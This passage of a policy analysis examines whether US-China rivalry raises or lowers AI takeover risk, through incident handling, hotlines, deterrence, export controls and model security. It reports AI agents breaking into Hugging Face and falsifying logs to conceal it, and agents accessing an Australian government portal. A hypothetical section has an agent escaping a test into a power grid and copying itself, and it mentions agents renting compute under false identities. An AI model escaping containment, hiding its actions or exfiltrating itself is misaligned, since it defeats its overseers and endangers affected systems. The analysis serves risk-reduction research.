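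The record so far should therefore get a likelihood ratio close to 1. An analyst might give several meetings with no known exchange a probability of 0.8 if rivalry raises takeover risk and 0.7 if it lowers it, a ratio of about 1.1. The second figure is high because delay could reduce the risk by more than the loss of safety information increases it. If a Chinese laboratory adopted an American safeguard after an accident, and its engineers said they wouldn't otherwise have had it, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.05. The ratio would then be 0.4, which favours the view that rivalry lowers the risk but is far from proof.

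## How AI incidents are handled during crises

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system its developer never meant it to enter, someone has to notice, stop the agent and warn the system's owner. Rivalry could delay all of these steps. A government might hide the incident to avoid embarrassment, or the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack by a rival and retaliate while the agent kept running. But fear of retaliation is also a good reason to stop an agent at once, and a country that expects foreign hackers may spot an intruder sooner.

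### What to record

Researchers can compare incidents only if they record the same facts about each one:

- How long the agent acted before anyone noticed. The developer and the victim may notice on different days, so each needs its own date.
- How long it took until someone told the affected party.
- Who heard first, such as the victim, the developer's own government or the press.
- Whether the victim treated the event as an accident or an attack.
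- Whether the developer stopped the system or kept it running.
- Whether governments used a channel between them, and whether anyone answered.

If rivalry makes incidents more dangerous, incidents between rival blocs should involve longer silences, more accusations and more systems left running than similar incidents between allies. If rivalry makes people more careful, victims should notice incidents sooner and developers should stop their systems faster.

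It can be hard to say whether an AI incident is an accident. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) uses "accident" for cases in which an AI system malfunctions, and "inadvertent escalation" for cases in which leaders or operators use AI inappropriately and make a situation worse. An agent that breaks into a network to finish its task doesn't fit either description well. It may have chosen its target and concealed its activity although no person wanted it to. Incidents of this kind matter most for takeover risk, and a hostile government is unlikely to believe that nobody intended them.

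### The cases of 2026

Three incidents in 2026 involved OpenAI's agents.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | US government websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Broke in during a test | Gained access | Probed the sites |
| When | 11–13 July | 18 June | Over the summer |
| Who was affected | Another company | An allied government | The developer's own government |
| When the news came out | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | OpenAI disclosed the probes in late September |
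| Longest known delay | 9 days from the start until OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, on 20 July | 84 days from access until the government knew | Unknown without exact dates |

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. To Hugging Face, such a coordinated and concealed intrusion must have looked much like a deliberate attack. If the agents had entered a Chinese network, the American government could not have explained the intrusion to Beijing for nine days, however good relations were, because nobody in the United States had an explanation.

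The 84 days in the Australian case could reflect poor monitoring, if OpenAI didn't notice the access until early September, or slow disclosure, if it noticed in June and waited to tell the victim. Rivalry is more likely to affect disclosure than detection, so researchers need to know when the developer noticed the access.

All three incidents happened in peacetime, and none crossed from one bloc to the other. They give a baseline for judging later cases but don't test the effect of rivalry. If China learned of an American agent's intrusion 84 days late, that alone would not suggest that rivalry had caused the delay, since Australia, a close American ally, waited just as long. The baseline is also narrow because it comes from a single developer. OpenAI later paused some of its training and stopped the agents involved, but a company under government pressure in a crisis might act differently.

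### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, alongside their wider dialogue on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two presidents' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

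The governments have settled little beyond the channel's existence. They have not publicly defined what counts as an incident, required anyone to report one, or named the people who would answer.

#### What counts as an incident

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In earlier talks, the governments discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reached the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína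 közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

The threshold for using the channel affects how useful it would be against takeover. If the threshold is high, officials will get few calls and take each one seriously, but they may never hear about an agent that escaped and did no damage. Such escapes are the least harmful warnings that a kind of model is misaligned. A low threshold would bring officials these reports, along with many about ordinary hacking.

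#### Who reports and who answers

Triolo thinks each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. As the Australian case shows, a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received.

A hotline shortens only the last part of the delay in warning Beijing. This example adds three invented figures to the nine days that OpenAI needed to identify its agents: one day for the company to tell Washington, one for officials to decide what to say and one to reach the right person in Beijing. The total is 12 days. A perfect hotline would cut it to 11, while identifying the agents faster could save more than a week.

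The channel came out of trade negotiations. Global Times reports that China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set up the AI dialogue because they lead those negotiations. Neither is an obvious choice for judging technical evidence, such as whether a server log shows that an AI agent has escaped. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for such a channel, argues that the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

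Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover how to handle uncontrollable agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication. The two countries will need to decide which line to use for an incident that involves both AI and the military. Lawfare gives the example of an American military drone that malfunctions in the South China Sea, where Washington may want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behavior is unintended.

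#### Whether it would survive a crisis

The model for AI hotlines is the direct link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963 after official messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the link to tell Soviet leaders that American carrier aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and had no other purpose. An AI hotline would serve a similar purpose, but the government using it might know less about what its AI system was doing than Johnson knew about his aircraft.

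In 1971 the superpowers also agreed to warn each other about nuclear weapons accidents and some planned missile launches. Lawfare proposes a similar agreement for AI, which could include notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. These routine notices would also help in a crisis, because officials who already exchange messages every month know whom to call.

The American experience with China is less encouraging. The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and the two defence ministries have had one since 2008. But China cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two presidents did not agree to resume them until November 2023. If channels close when relations are worst, they would be unavailable when governments are most likely to misread an escaped AI agent.

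Experts disagree about how much to expect from the AI channel. Triolo thinks it could remain useful under tension if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies into line with their stated aims.

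Trade may provide an early test. The truce between the United States and China expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and China has threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions. If the truce collapses and officials still exchange test messages and incident reports, that would be modest evidence that the channel can keep working during a dispute. If China suspends the channel as a bargaining tool, rivalry will have interrupted a safety measure unrelated to tariffs.

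### Earlier crises

Four dangerous accidents that rival governments handled in the past give some idea of how rivalry affects disclosure and restraint, although in each case it is hard to know what friendlier governments would have done.

#### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's warning satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real American attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Engineers later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

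Rivalry made the alarm more dangerous. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and less than four weeks earlier their air force had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Rivalry also discouraged them from telling Washington about the fault, because that would have revealed a weakness in Soviet defences. The story stayed secret until the 1990s. One man chose restraint on his own judgement, without the help of a call between governments. His success is also weak evidence of how often such alarms end well, because few people would be left to study one that ended in nuclear war.

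#### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Moscow announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Soviet leaders worried about handing the West a propaganda victory, and Mikhail Gorbachev later accused Western media of spreading lies about the disaster.

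But Poland, a Soviet ally, got no early warning either, and Soviet officials waited about a day and a half to evacuate the town next to the Chernobyl plant. If the government kept silent towards rivals, allies and its own citizens alike, rivalry explains only part of the delay, and the Soviet system's general secrecy probably explains more.

Rivalry also did not prevent cooperation after the accident. In August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account of it. In September, five months after the accident and with the Cold War still going on, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because foreign detectors pick up radiation whatever a government says, while an escaped AI agent may leave no obvious trace.

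#### The aircraft collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them, although a hotline between the two countries' presidents had existed for three years. Each government blamed the other. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the US government sent a carefully worded letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

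Both planes were there because of the rivalry, which also turned the question of what had happened into a dispute about fault. Yet neither government used force, and each accepted a letter that it could describe differently at home. China inspected the plane and returned it in pieces in July. An AI incident might lead to a similar dispute, because the victim would hold the servers and logs the developer needed to find out what went wrong.

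#### The balloon of 2023

In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace. China expressed regret only after the Americans had found it, and said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon, and an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. When the US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, China refused.

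In February 2023, American commanders waited until a Chinese surveillance balloon was over the sea before shooting it down, so that the wreckage would not hurt anyone. Over the following days, fighters shot down three smaller objects, which President Biden later said most likely belonged to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The real intrusion had apparently made American forces quicker to treat unidentified objects as threats. A country that had just suffered an AI intrusion could likewise mistake harmless faults for further attacks.

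Delay did not make the dangerous object more powerful in any of these cases. The American plane sat on a runway in Hainan while diplomats argued for 11 days. An escaped AI agent might copy itself to other computers in that time. A restrained response like the one in 2001, when no shots were fired and diplomats slowly exchanged letters, was adequate then but could be too slow for an AI incident.

### An agent in the power grid

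Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, thinks analysts still need to work out in detail how an AI mistake might start a war. In a hypothetical scenario, American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan when a US laboratory's agent escapes from a test and enters the network that controls a Chinese province's electricity. Chinese engineers notice after six hours, and the laboratory after ten.

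The laboratory can stop every copy it controls, but some copies may already be running on Chinese computers. Washington must decide whether to tell Beijing. Telling Beijing would reveal that an American model can get into a well-defended grid and that its developer lost control of the model. If Washington says nothing, Chinese leaders will have to guess why an American program is in their grid during a standoff. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

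Tension makes this harder because it changes what Chinese officials expect. In an invented example, they would consider such an intrusion 20% likely to be deliberate in a quiet month and 80% likely during the standoff. Washington calls to say it was an accident. Chinese officials believe it would make this call after 80% of accidents, but also after 20% of attacks, because an attacker who had been caught might lie. The call lowers their estimate to 6% in the quiet month, but only to 50% during the standoff.

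A call made before Chinese engineers had noticed anything would be more convincing, because it would ruin a real attack. Suppose Washington would call this early after 40% of accidents and 2% of attacks. During the standoff, such a call would lower China's estimate of the probability of an attack from 80% to 17%. But the laboratory would have to notice what its own agent was doing before the victim did, which did not happen at Hugging Face.

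The responses in the table would be evidence about whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk. The last column gives a reason to doubt each inference.

| Decision | Suggests that rivalry raises the risk | Suggests that rivalry lowers it | What else could explain the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Officials ask the laboratory to keep it running, because they want access to the grid | The laboratory stops every copy at once, for fear of retaliation | How good its shutdown system is |
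| Telling Beijing | Washington orders the laboratory to keep quiet | Washington calls before China has noticed | When the laboratory noticed |
| Judging the event | Beijing calls it an attack and retaliates | Beijing asks for evidence first, because a mistake could start a war | How clear the logs are |
| Tracing the copies | Each side hides its logs, so copies survive | Engineers exchange enough information to find them all | Laws on privacy or trade secrets |
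| Changing the rules afterwards | Both sides let AI defend their networks without human review | Both sides keep agents under test off the internet | The cost of each measure |

Researchers would need to compare these responses with the responses to a similar intrusion into an ally's grid, such as Canada's. In a hypothetical example, the laboratory takes two hours to stop an agent in the Canadian grid but 20 minutes to stop one in the Chinese grid. Its government tells Canada within five days but tells China after 30. Rivalry would then have made the laboratory quicker to stop its agent and the government slower to admit the incident.

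The effect on takeover risk would depend on where the copies were. If they were all on the laboratory's computers, the faster shutdown would matter more than the later notice, which might do little harm. If some had reached Chinese servers, only people in China could remove them, and 25 more days without notice could be disastrous.

No real case of this kind appears to be public. According to The Straits Times, Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but he was describing attacks, not agents that had escaped their developers. Sisson also separates deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. The Tsinghua commentary cites the Hugging Face incident to argue for sustained communication between the two governments, though both the developer and the victim were American companies.

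The lack of a public case is very weak evidence. Perhaps no agent has crossed between the blocs, or perhaps one has and the governments kept it secret. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance it happened in 2026. If rivalry raises takeover risk, partly through secrecy, the chance that the public would have heard about it might be 20%. If rivalry lowers the risk, partly because frightened governments warn each other, that chance might be 50%. The probability of hearing nothing is then 94% if rivalry raises the risk and 85% if it lowers it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favor of rivalry raising the risk.

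## Signs that rivalry slows or restrains AI development

Rivalry could lower the risk of AI takeover by preventing or delaying the most dangerous systems, even while it leads developers to shorten tests and keep incidents secret. It could do this in four ways, and different observations would support or count against each.

| Mechanism | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
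| Threats of sabotage deter a dash for superintelligence | A government or company slows a project because it expects an attack | A state openly begins a dash, and its rival does nothing |
| Export controls delay a rival | The rival's models fall further behind after controls tighten | The gap stays the same or shrinks, and no other cause explains it |
| Security rules make models harder to steal | Laboratories adopt strict rules because of foreign spies, and known attempts at theft then fail | A rival steals a leading model despite the rules |
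| Governments watch developers more closely | Officials who fear a rival hold a model back until testers have checked it | Officials cite the rival as a reason to skip the checks |

Threats of sabotage can restrain whoever is ahead. Export controls slow only the trailing bloc, so they don't directly reduce the risk from a misaligned system that the leading bloc builds first. They lower the risk of takeover if they delay a careless follower's system, or if the leader uses its longer lead to be careful.

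### How threats of sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has six steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whatever happens. If it keeps control of the AI, it could dominate them. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone.
2. The most dangerous route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.
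3. Rivals can find such a project. It needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and a single flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software may be enough for spies.
4. Rivals can interfere by degrees. They can start with espionage, go on to spoil the training in secret, and then openly hack data centres or power plants. Beyond that are missile strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities.
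5. Developers can't easily protect themselves. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.
6. Each state therefore expects its rivals to wreck any dash for superintelligence, and none attempts one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, and that the stalemate could postpone superintelligence and prevent many losses of control. They don't expect the stalemate to last for decades. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build unfortified data centres far from cities. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections could help rivals tell whether a data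 centre is being used in a rush to build superintelligence or to run ordinary chatbots.

If MAIM works, it would restrain AI development more than the other three mechanisms. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a racing state tries to slow only its rival, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. The threat of sabotage also applies while AI is recursively improving itself, which is when Hendrycks and colleagues think developers are most likely to lose control.

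### Objections and replies

#### Observability

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China can't watch each other well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model built with far less infrastructure than leading American models needed. A state might mistake a harmless project, such as buying chips for a national cloud service, for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack it. It might also miss a real attempt. If each side fears missing one, each has a reason to strike early, and each knows that the other does too.

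Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least includes measures to improve it. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. R1 is also an imperfect counterexample, because running thousands of AI researchers at once would probably take far more computing power than running one efficient model. But these arguments support inspections more than they support threats of sabotage, since rivals could in principle agree to inspections without such threats.

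#### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. If AI did 30% of a laboratory's research one year, 60% the next and 90% the year after, a rival that tolerated each increase would never reach an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research is a usable red line, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout at once, while growing automation inside a private company is much easier to overlook. The example is therefore better evidence that vague threats deter sudden attacks than that they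 deter gradual progress.

#### Escalation

A threat to sabotage AI may not be believable if carrying it out could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite an American policy from 2018 that allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and suggest that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. He also points out that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack, so the threat might make a state hurry to get there. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence but warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain.

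Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence can be useful without stopping a project. A developer that expects attacks must spend money on defence that it could have spent on research, and it may choose less provocative methods. This is a good argument that threats cause some delay. But the same developer might hide its work and admit fewer outside testers, which would make a misaligned system harder to catch.

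Mazarr would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their societies and AI industries more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Either plan might make war less likely, but could also raise the risk of AI takeover. If fear of sabotage restrains a rush to build superintelligence, protecting AI projects from sabotage would remove that restraint.

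#### Damage to safety work

Sabotage could also make AI less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with training data and with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) among the available methods. Such tampering might ruin the training that makes a model follow instructions but leave its abilities intact. They also note that training is unpredictable even without bugs, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. Engineers would find it harder to tell whether a strange result came from a spy or from misalignment. An attack that destroyed a data centre would also take computing power away from safety researchers.

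#### Whether the threat restrains anyone yet

Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, thinks neither government behaves as if a sudden, decisive breakthrough were near. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies plan to attempt a recursion. So fear of sabotage has apparently not restrained the companies so far, although it could grow as a recursion gets closer.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr offers a simpler explanation for this than deterrence: Chinese experts care as much about putting AI to use as about having the strongest model. Better evidence of deterrence would be a record of officials cancelling a training run because they expected an attack. Governments would probably keep such a record secret, so its absence is only weak evidence that sabotage threats don't work.

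### Export controls and the chips that reached China

The United States imposed broad controls on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and added more in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain. Some delay is therefore likely, but this finding doesn't show how much.

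In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Under rules from January 2026, Washington reviews each application separately, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

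By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, far less than they cost, so the two figures can't refer to the same chips. Neither figure shows how many H200s are working in China.

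Washington had approved these sales, but Beijing kept the chips out because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. Attributing the shortage to American controls alone would therefore overstate their effect. But Beijing probably wants its own chip industry partly because it doesn't trust the United States to keep supplying chips. Rivalry may thus slow Chinese AI through both American export controls and Chinese limits on imports, at least until Chinese chips are as good as American ones.

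Chinese companies also had other ways to get computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how they rented time on restricted chips in foreign data centres, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that such leaks are hard to stop because export controls don't give officials the means to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through another country or block access over the internet, even though the controls assume that officials can do all three.

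In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to end the rentals with a new rule, which it says should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS 2026). Sellers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting Washington to relax it, but his complaint suggests that Chinese companies relied on rented chips.

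If the rule works, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, after companies have used up the computing power they already have. However, it will be hard to separate the rule's effect from that of a halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments to China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), two days after Nvidia announced the halt without explaining it. Researchers may be able to estimate only the combined effect.

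If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, export controls shift computing power from China to other buyers without reducing the world's total. One of those buyers may be an American laboratory that uses the chips to build a dangerous system sooner. Only a reduction in the total number of chips, such as a war over Taiwan might cause, would slow both blocs.

### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere often measure the gap between models by how many months ago the leader was as capable as the follower is now. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

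A more detailed comparison comes from a test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The British institute and its American counterpart tested the model's hacking abilities together. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

| Task | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
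|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Most serious kind of break-in, on 41 recent software flaws | None | About 20 |

The size of the gap depends on the task. Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through the network as the American models, but it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. It scored 32% overall on the set of software flaws, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing.

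The same paper allows a rough estimate of the gap in months. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack. Four months later, Kimi K3 completed just over half of the test it was given. If the two tests were equally hard, which is uncertain, Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best public models.

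These estimates have limits. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Kimi K3's overall score comes from a single set of 41 tasks. A model's hacking ability may not reflect its ability in AI research, which matters more for a dash to superintelligence. And Chinese developers may have better models they haven't released.

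Even an exact figure for the gap wouldn't show what export controls had achieved, because the gap might have been just as large without them. Comparing the gap before and after a change in the controls would be more informative, unless developers had found a cheaper training method in the meantime.

A constant gap in months can also become more important as research speeds up. If AI research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as five years do now. The follower would then have more reason to consider sabotage, and perhaps to cut its own tests.

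### Guarding models from theft

Strict security could lower takeover risk by making it harder for a rival to steal a model and run it without the developer's safeguards. It may also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself outside the developer's systems, since controls that keep intruders from taking the weights can also keep the model from sending them out.

Rivalry gives laboratories a reason to protect their models from theft, but many had not installed such protections by 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories remarkably lax, and Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. AI Frontiers reported some signs of improvement. Security is hard to measure because a successful thief may leave no trace. Outsiders could instead track whether laboratories hire independent teams to attempt a theft, how often those teams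 succeed, and whether they succeed less often after officials warn about foreign spies.

Security also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and damage them. A laboratory that keeps out every foreign spy removes both conditions. Rivalry therefore can't lower the risk fully through both security and deterrence, and adding their separate benefits overestimates the total. Inspections could reduce the conflict by letting rivals see what a project is doing without giving them the model.

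### China as a reason for and against limits

American leaders have often cited competition with China as a reason to build AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Trump himself has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

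In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He cited the technology's enormous potential, but also said that people had to be careful with it. The speech is therefore weaker evidence about rivalry than the promise to remove barriers, because a president might reject international rules even if no other country had advanced AI.

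Fear of foreign powers has also led to one of the strictest government interventions so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the official reason was concern about cybersecurity. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations.

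The order shows that a government can withdraw a leading model within days, which could be valuable if a model turned out to be misaligned. But it applied to allies as well as China, and officials would have worried about criminals having such a model even without a rival state. It also restricted who could use the models without requiring Anthropic to test them further. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly criticize regulation in general because they think officials pay too much attention to release terms and too little to how companies contain their models, even though poor containment allowed OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face.

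Under November's rule on rented chips, chip sellers must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own those customers. If data centres made these checks properly, the rule might have the unintended benefit of making it harder for an AI agent to rent computing power through a false company. However, the checks are for Chinese ownership, and an agent could pretend to be a business from another country.

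Most of this oversight controls who gets AI and chips. Evidence that rivalry makes governments check models for misalignment would be more relevant to takeover risk. For example, officials might delay an American model because they feared a failure would help China, and then require the developer to fix the faults testers found.

### What the leader does with a lead

If export controls do put China further behind, the benefit depends on whether people use the extra time for safety work or preparation. If American developers use it only to extend their lead, Chinese systems will arrive later, but American systems will be no safer.

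A simple way to test this is to compare the extra caution with the extra lead:

$$\text{share spent on caution}=\frac{\text{extra days of testing and safety delays}}{\text{extra days of lead}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a new chip rule extends the American lead by 90 days. If laboratories then test each major model for 30 days longer, they have used a third of the extra lead for caution. If testing and release speed stay the same, they have used none of it. Researchers should also check what happens during the extra days, because a laboratory might delay a model for commercial reasons and do no additional safety work.

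Competition among American companies makes it hard to use the country's lead over China to slow AI development, even if everyone wants to. A laboratory six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its closest American competitor would lose first place at home if it paused alone for three months. A common American rule could let all the laboratories pause for three months and still stay ahead of China. So a lead over a rival state is much more likely to make AI safer if the government also limits commercial competition.

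The evidence about how American developers would use a lead is mixed. Anthropic's safety policy allows for slowing down if the company has a significant lead. But Hendrycks and Khoja quote its CEO, Dario Amodei, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to build better AI. Someone seeking that advantage would use the lead to go faster. Amodei has since called for developers to pace themselves, so his view may have changed, or he may think a country can pace development and still gain a durable advantage.

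OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 would have used only about 8% of a six-month lead over China. The lead may have made the pause easier to accept, but the company gave its agents' behaviour as the reason. The government has shown less interest in restraint, since Bessent treats the lead as a defence against Chinese models. Even if he is right that the lead also made talks with China possible, it has not necessarily led to more testing.

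The new chip rule provides a chance to see whether American laboratories test for longer when their lead grows. An analyst might put the probability that they do at 0.1 if rivalry raises takeover risk and 0.3 if rivalry lowers it, a likelihood ratio of 0.33. If they don't test for longer, the evidence is much weaker, with a ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, because rivalry could still lower the risk through fear of sabotage or a shortage of chips even if the leader didn't use its lead for more testing.

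## Whether the answer can be learned in time

November's chip rule could show whether American laboratories would use a longer lead for safety, but not until well into 2027. By then it may be too late to act on the result. The decision deadline is the last date on which knowing the net sign (whether rivalry raises or lowers takeover risk overall) could still change the outcome. Nobody knows that date, and different decisions may have different deadlines. For example, a government could lose its influence over the chip supply long before it loses the power to inspect a data centre.

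### How the deadline could arrive

Government policies can become hard to reverse. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how Congress amended several parts of the law in 1954 to encourage private nuclear power, with mixed results. The policy was partly reversible, but a similar eight-year delay could be far too long for AI. Chip policy could also become hard to reverse, because of changes in industry rather than law. Once Chinese factories can make all the advanced chips that Chinese laboratories need, lifting every US export control could change very little.

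AI development could also become too fast for any government to influence. In Gan's scenario of an 18-month takeoff, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish. Gan also assumes three-quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months. A government that waited until the halfway point to open negotiations would have about 3 months, less than most treaties take to negotiate.

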